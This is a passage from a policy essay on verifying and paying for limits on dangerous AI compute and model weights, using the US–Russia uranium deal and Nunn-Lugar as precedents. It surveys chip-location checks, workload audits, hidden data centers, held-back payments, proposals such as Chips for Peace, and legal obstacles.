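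The easiest way for Russia to cheat on the uranium deal was to keep its bomb material and sell newly made reactor fuel instead. To rule this out, American monitors watched Russian plants dilute the bomb material, although the agreement avoided the rigid verification of earlier arms treaties, according to *HEU Transparency Program*. Monitors could visit each plant up to six times a year, for at most five days each time, with 30 working days' notice. In August 1996 they opened a permanent office at one plant in the Urals, where they could see the work daily.

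US monitors put seals on containers, copied Russian records and took measurements. The more enriched uranium is, the more gamma rays its uranium-235 gives off, so monitors could use a detector outside a sealed container to confirm that the warhead parts inside were weapons-grade. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year.

These measurements covered only the hours when monitors were present, so the United States also wanted instruments in the pipes to track the dilution continuously. Russia agreed in October 1996 and received $100 million that December as an advance on later deliveries. In a September 1999 audit, GAO found that only one of the three diluting plants had the instruments, and that they weren't yet in routine use. The other two plants eventually got them, but Russia had little reason to hurry because it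 had already received the money.

About a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 arrived before monitoring began at the plants that made it. American officials accepted this to get the uranium out of Russia quickly, which was reasonable when theft was the main worry. They had no access to the plants that took warheads apart, and their instruments couldn't show whether the uranium came from a warhead. Russia had an estimated 1,270 tons of highly enriched uranium at the end of 1994, not all of it from weapons, so Russia could have sold other stocks and kept more warheads. The monitoring cost $44 million over five years, about 5 percent of what USEC had paid Russia by April 1999.

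The Nunn-Lugar audit teams mostly counted equipment such as cranes, trucks and railcars. Where Russia kept them out of warhead storage sites, Russian officials photographed the equipment with American cameras, including in each picture an identifier that the Americans had supplied. These photographs proved only that the equipment was there that day. In June 2001 GAO concluded that the Pentagon had reasonable assurance that at least 95 percent of the aid was serving its purpose, but warned that the teams weren't assessing whether the projects worked. Within a year, Russia admitted that the rocket fuel intended for the Krasnoyarsk plant was gone.

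Refusing access to nuclear sites eventually cost Russia American money for security work. GAO reported in 2003 that, as of January, the Energy Department still couldn't enter 74 percent of the buildings in Russia's nuclear weapons complex. American agencies wouldn't pay for security work they couldn't confirm, so they left much of it undone. The Russian navy gave them access and got security improvements at 33 sites.

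### Why holders keep inspectors out

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman explain refusals of this kind with a model of two states, one of which could arm in secret. A deal between them requires monitoring that is good enough to deter secret arming but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal and attacking.

Suppose a deal needs at least a 50 percent chance of catching cheating. Announced visits have a 30 percent chance and surprise visits 70 percent, so the payer needs surprise visits. If surprise visits would also show the payer which buildings to bomb, the holder refuses, and no deal is possible even though both sides want one. In the model, if inspections had no military value, the two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because the holder could allow as much inspection as the payer needed.

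Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. They argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Another common explanation is that he wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and both could be true. Their evidence from between the world wars is easier to interpret. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies, which inspectors would have had to check.

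The trade-off should be milder where civilian firms own the sites and keep few other secrets there. Most data centers fit that description, but military ones don't. Commercial data centers can be targets too, so a register of sites could help an attacker. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Inspectors could also be spies. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that someone who can walk into a shared data center can plant a listening device near a rival's servers.

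### Six claims about AI

| The holder's claim | How to check it | State in late 2026 | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| These chips were destroyed | Test them, then watch the shredding | Ready | Whether the holder has others |
| These chips are at this site | Inspections, seals and cameras, or timed signals | Inspections ready; signals demonstrated | What the chips are doing |
| They run only permitted work | Usage records, limits on connections | Mostly unbuilt | Small or well-disguised jobs |
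| No other chips exist | Sales records, satellites, informants | Works best for large sites | Small, scattered sites |
| These weights were deleted | Watch the drive being overwritten | Ready | Whether other copies exist |
| No copy remains | No direct test | None | Everything that matters |

### Chips that the payer knows about

A payer should test chips before shredding them, because the holder could hand over broken ones. Modern AI chips contain a secret key that can prove their identity. An inspector could switch on each chip, check its identity and run a short speed test.

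Inspectors can also confirm that chips are at a site by counting them, recording their serial numbers and installing cameras. According to Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this could start immediately wherever the holder allows visits.

To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the exchange. Suppose the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, with a server nearby. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometers away, so even at the speed of light a signal needs more than 12 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

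The weak point is that someone who extracted a chip's cryptographic key could load it onto a machine in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. An offline chip doesn't respond at all, so the payer would have to treat a missing response as a reason to inspect in person.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100. It cites estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost at most about $12.5 million a year, far less than a buyback. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, but a holder that meant to cheat wouldn't install it.

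American law doesn't yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require them for exported AI chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking.

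The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose between timed signals, on-site audits and other methods, and gives it a year to act. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, so owners who know the date could move chips beforehand. The department could fix this by auditing at random times. The bill would do little about Chinese-made chips or chips that smugglers have already delivered, which are the ones a payer would most want to find.

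### What the chips are doing

A payer can know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log. For this to work, any time the log doesn't account for must be too short to hide a forbidden job.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. MIRI's draft agreement rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second and limits training runs to 10^24 operations. At that speed, a run at the limit takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the month's total. To rule out such a run that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's chip-hours. Even 1 percent unexplained each month would be enough to hide one within four months.

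Rerunning jobs also needs a data center that both sides trust not to leak the holder's code, and nobody has built one. A cruder method doesn't require inspecting the code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer questions send out only text. Inspectors could therefore let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

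But 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 operations on their own in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or some check on long jobs. They would also have to find every cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that devices for monitoring traffic have to intercept nearly all of it to be effective. A slow line also doesn't prevent the holder from running a dangerous model, because hacking instructions are text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

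A payer that has funded a safer model for a hospital or cloud provider needs to check that the model in use is the one it tested. Confidential computing can help, because the chip can produce a fingerprint of the code and weights it is running without revealing them. Current chips may not withstand tampering by a determined state, but they should be good enough for a hospital.

### Chips that nobody has declared

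A holder could also hide chips, which would make checking much harder. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and scattered sites can increasingly train a model together. Tracking works better for future chips than for existing ones. Estimates of the number of chips already smuggled into China differ more than fivefold, so an inspector who found 600,000 wouldn't know whether there were more to find.

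Large sites are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, averaging about 200 megawatts each. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI acknowledges its search of public sources can miss sites below 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could power about 70,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 operations in about four hours. Intelligence agencies would do better because they can also use informants, intercepted messages and customs records, but a site of a few megawatts could still pass for an ordinary warehouse or factory.

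A holder could also spread chips over many sites too small to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this gap in MIRI's draft agreement, which exempted clusters of up to 16 H100s. Because that limit could miss chips with little computing power but a lot of memory, MIRI has added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per cluster. The change cuts the number of Nvidia H20 chips that someone could keep in one unregistered cluster from about 107 to 13.

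MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a cheat to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites in such a network. If each technician had a 1 percent chance of reporting the network in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent with 100 technicians and about 10 percent with ten.

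MIRI concludes that a cheater is very unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That seems right under its proposed treaty, in which governments would first register most of the world's chips and could then demand inspections anywhere. A payer whose contract covered a few sites in one country would have neither advantage. It could still offer rewards to informants, though their own government might punish them.

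### Weights

An inspector can easily check that a developer has deleted one file. The developer gives the inspector a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code computed from the whole file, and the inspector runs the model briefly to check that it performs as well as the real one. The inspector then fills the drive with random data and reads all of it back. If every byte matches, the drive has no room left for the weights.

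Confirming that a file was deleted from one drive doesn't show whether other drives hold copies. Unlike burned uranium, a deleted file may leave any number of identical copies behind. Even searching a thousand drives wouldn't rule them out, because an employee could have carried one home in a pocket.

A payer can get only indirect evidence that no usable copy of the weights remains, and most of it has to come from before the deal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. If a developer had always kept the weights encrypted, with the keys locked in tamper-proof hardware, destroying the keys would make every copy useless. A complete record of outgoing traffic would also be some evidence that the weights had not been copied elsewhere. But labs at or below the third of RAND's five security levels probably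 can't offer either kind of evidence for models they have already trained.

A payer would do better to buy a promise it can check, such as a promise not to publish the model. If the weights appear online, testers can compare their fingerprint with the original model's. The payer would still not know whether the holder's own military was using a copy.

### Holding back part of the money

When the payer might catch cheating only later, it can keep part of the payment until then. Let P be the whole payment, s the share held back, d the chance of detecting cheating before the last installment, and g the holder's gain from cheating. A holder that cheats gains g but has a chance d of losing the held-back money, sP. Honesty therefore pays when

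d × s × P ≥ g.

With P = 100, d = 0.5 and g = 30, the payer has to hold back at least 60 percent.

| Chance of detection (d) | Smallest share to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 percent |
| 0.5 | 60 percent |
| 0.3 | 100 percent |
| 0.1 | No share is enough unless P rises to 300 |

Holding back money can replace some inspection. If the holder will accept only visits that give a 30 percent chance of detection, the payer can still make honesty worthwhile by paying nothing until the end. Waiting longer also helps. With a 20 percent chance of detection each year, the total chance is 49 percent after three years and 67 percent after five, so the share of the payment that must be held back falls from 61 to 45 percent. With AI, though, most of the gain from cheating comes early, while the hidden chips or weights are still among the best.

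The holder also has to believe that the money will come. Let c be the chance that an honest holder never receives the held-back share, because a new government cancels the deal or inspectors wrongly accuse the holder of cheating. The held-back money is then worth less to the holder, and the condition becomes

d × (1 − c) × s × P ≥ g.

In the first example, the minimum share the payer must hold back rises from 60 to 75 percent when c is 0.2. At 0.4 the payer must hold back the full payment, and above 0.4 even that is not enough. A payer with a poor record therefore has to hold back more from a holder that already trusts it less. Depositing the money with a neutral third party would lower c if the two sides also agreed in advance who decides whether the holder has cheated.

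Under Nunn-Lugar's service contracts in the recipient countries, the United States paid for each stage of work only after an American official had accepted it. This suits a job with a clear end, such as scrapping a submarine or shredding chips, where the payer can see the result on the day it pays. A promise to keep no copy of a model never reaches a point where the payer can see that it has been kept. If the chance of catching a hidden copy is 5 percent, the payer in the example would have to offer 600 and hold back all of it to offset a gain of 30.

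## Who would pay, who would accept, and what has been proposed?

Nunn-Lugar depended on holders that were short of money and afraid of theft. Few holders of dangerous AI are poor, so a payer needs to know what else they would accept. This differs across four groups of holders, and China belongs to two.

### What each group would want

China is the rival closest to the frontier. Euronews (2026) cites a Stanford finding that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. Beijing doesn't need cash, and it seems to want American chips less than Chinese companies do. Those companies smuggle in chips and rent others abroad, but when Washington approved sales of advanced chips, Chinese buyers held off because of guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*.

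Beijing would probably want the United States to stop too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes such a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. This is arms control, and money would play only a minor part, such as paying the inspectors. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement is unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar scare.

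States that host large data centers, such as the Gulf states and Malaysia, mostly want chips. Instead of money, a payer that controls the supply can offer permission to buy chips, as in the G42 deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes American practice in the Middle East as "a big announcement followed by a slow drip of exports." Releasing chips slowly gives the payer something to withhold at each step.

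Malaysia and its neighbors are poorer than the Gulf states, and Chinese customers bring them business. In November 2026 the United States closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American compute abroad, and began to require licences for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, mostly in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* adds that the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips. Security assistance would suit governments in the region. A payer could fund customs officers and data center audits, much as Nunn-Lugar now pays for border security.

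Labs in China and France, among other states, publish strong models. These labs want users, revenue and compute, so a payer could offer one of them free compute in return for safety tests before release. Supplying 2,000 H100-equivalents would cost $30 million a year at the $15,000 per unit that OpenAI paid. The lab might use the chips to train a stronger model, so the payer should keep them in its own data centers and limit what they run.

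The last group is sanctioned states, such as Iran and North Korea, and anyone else holding stolen technology. They want sanctions relief and cash, so they are the easiest to tempt and the most likely to invent threats. They are also the least likely to admit inspectors. Their stocks of compute are probably small, so keeping chips from them costs less than buying chips back. A buyback makes more sense when such a government falls or changes course. Venezuela's last highly enriched uranium left the country within months of Maduro's removal, and a payer with money set aside could collect a fallen government's chips just as quickly.

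### Proposals that offer access

No prominent proposal seems to copy Nunn-Lugar directly. Most offer access to chips or AI systems as the reward for good behavior.

In their 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues divide what rich states could share into money, access to finished systems, and development resources such as compute. They suggest tying access to compliance with safety rules. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the report, mention a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries.

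The payments could be large, but most would not remove any dangerous capability. A country with no advanced lab and few chips gives up little by signing a safety standard. Paying it might still be worthwhile, because it could otherwise become a haven for developers avoiding the rules elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the case for sharing AI's benefits. The market may spread those benefits without help, since people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and sharing may spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones.

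*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, more closely links sharing AI's economic gains and technology with nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. However, it is mainly about poorer countries, which hold few of those capabilities today.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and share the benefits. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, which comes fairly close to payment. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program of sharing civilian nuclear technology. In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor that ran on weapons-grade uranium, and it later paid other countries to convert reactors of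 that type. Chips given as a reward could likewise become something that somebody later has to buy back.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency certified their AI regulation. Their reward would be permission to buy the chips, still at full price. Because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, a country that broke the rules couldn't rely on its existing stock for long. Belfield points out that one to three companies dominate many steps in making the chips, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

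Belfield judged in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small. Epoch AI's later estimate is much higher, which weakens the case for relying on permission alone.

The nonproliferation measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose rely on control rather than payment. A small payment would fit most easily with their proposal to verify that owners decommission obsolete chips, because those chips are cheap and their owners no longer much want them. Kazakhstan was in roughly the same position with its uranium.

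### Charging for access

American policy has lately moved the other way, toward making other countries pay. In March 2026, news reports described a draft Commerce Department rule with three tiers. Orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would face light checks, and larger orders would need advance approval. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that above 200,000 chips for one buyer, the host government would have to give security guarantees and the buyer would have to invest in American AI.

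The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the reports, before formally issuing it. It had already struck a similar bargain with the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reports that the UAE had to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. China would also pay under an arrangement President Trump announced in December 2025, which allows American firms to sell it high-end chips if the US government receives 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

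A subsidy looks unnecessary if a buyer will accept security conditions and pay extra, but only while the chips have no good substitute. Tom's Hardware argues that unpredictable terms push customers to look for one. An American official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) says that China can offer models, and often the infrastructure they run on, free or at much lower cost. Mixing security with revenue also makes the purpose of the conditions less clear. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, objected that the draft rule seemed designed for bargaining with allies rather than for security.

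### Pressure instead of payment

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI if it would leave China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. Chips are the obvious thing to restrict. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects would give states leverage to demand inspections.

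Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates what controls could achieve by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030.

| American policy | If Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-making, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

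Strict controls produce a wider gap in both cases. Opponents say the controls speed up China's own chip industry, but even if they made fast growth certain, the gap would equal the best result from deal-making. In an earlier note, Rhodium Group called the results of American chip controls patchy so far, but thought it was too soon to declare them a failure. Advocates of tight controls add that American labs can safely slow down only if Chinese labs do too.

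A wider gap does not guarantee an agreement, however, and it could make Beijing more afraid to sign one. Pressure also has drawbacks that the table leaves out, such as Chinese retaliation. A threat works only if China believes the United States will lift it once China complies, so the deal still involves a reward and a commitment problem. Mehta's finding about nuclear programs also suggests that payment and pressure should be used together.

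Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, the two governments need a way to check on each other more than they need payments or threats.

### How much money there is

In 2002 the G8, a group of seven rich democracies and Russia, promised up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials. The United States was to provide half, and Russia was the main recipient. Donors to the Multilateral Fund agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. These sums are small compared with the size of the AI industry.

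| | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, 2024–2026 | $320 million |
| Pentagon's Nunn-Lugar program | $400 million to $500 million |
| G8 pledge of 2002 | $2 billion |
| UAE's promised investment in the United States | $140 billion |
| AI chips added worldwide in 2026, at the B200 price | $470 billion |

Adjusting for inflation since 2002 would nearly double the older figures but barely change the comparison. The G8's $2 billion a year would buy about 137,000 H100-equivalents, which the world now adds in less than two days.

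The same money buys much more when spent on security and safer deployments. By the earlier estimates, about $444 million a year, close to Nunn-Lugar's budget, would cover guarded models in 1,000 hospitals ($91 million), a well-funded testing center ($60 million), servers to check chip locations worldwide ($12.5 million) and security upgrades at four labs ($280 million). The lab figure is illustrative, and upgrades to the highest security level would cost far more.

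The US government could fund the payments from its share of chip sales. The 1.5 million H20 chips that China bought would have cost about $18 billion at $12,000 each, and a 25% share of that would be $4.5 billion, equal to ten years of Nunn-Lugar funding. But the United States would then be selling a rival more compute to pay for protection against the dangerous capabilities that compute makes possible.

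### Legal and political obstacles

Sanctions law complicates deals with the holders that most want cash. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution bans selling machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, to North Korea. Swapping North Korea's old chips for new ones with safeguards would need an exemption that any Council member could block. American presidents have more freedom to waive US sanctions. For instance, the United States bought Iranian heavy water in 2016, but the purchase was small and a later president could have refused to repeat it.

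Legislators are also reluctant to fund rivals. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on joint work with the Chinese government without special clearance. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) describes a bipartisan Senate resolution that backs "preserving American dominance in AI." Senators who want to limit chip sales to China are unlikely to pay Chinese labs. The wider political climate is also unfavorable. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 and that nuclear states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

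Nunn-Lugar was easier to defend because most of the money went to American contractors. An AI program could also spend most of its money on American companies. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models and security measures. Congress could subsidize those packages for poorer countries that accept inspections. This would work fairly well for hospitals and ministries but would do nothing about a Chinese lab.

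A payment to a government may also never reach the private company that bears the cost. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from 200,000 GB300 chips. Under the draft rule, American officials could have examined its sites across Europe. Nscale might have lost its chips if it refused to identify its customers, or lost the customers if it agreed. A payer would have to deal with such companies directly and cover that risk.

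Other countries may think rich states are buying a monopoly. Belfield expects critics to compare the Secure Chips Agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits only some states to have nuclear weapons. Fudan University's article argues that the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents." Clare and colleagues warn that sharing AI could leave recipients dependent on states that use that dependence to influence them.

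The charge is strongest when the payer keeps building what it pays others to give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to answer it by promising other states peaceful nuclear technology and committing the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament. Its members could not agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference. A state that pays others to limit their AI could hold its own labs to the same limits, but a Congress that wants American dominance would probably resist that even more than the spending.
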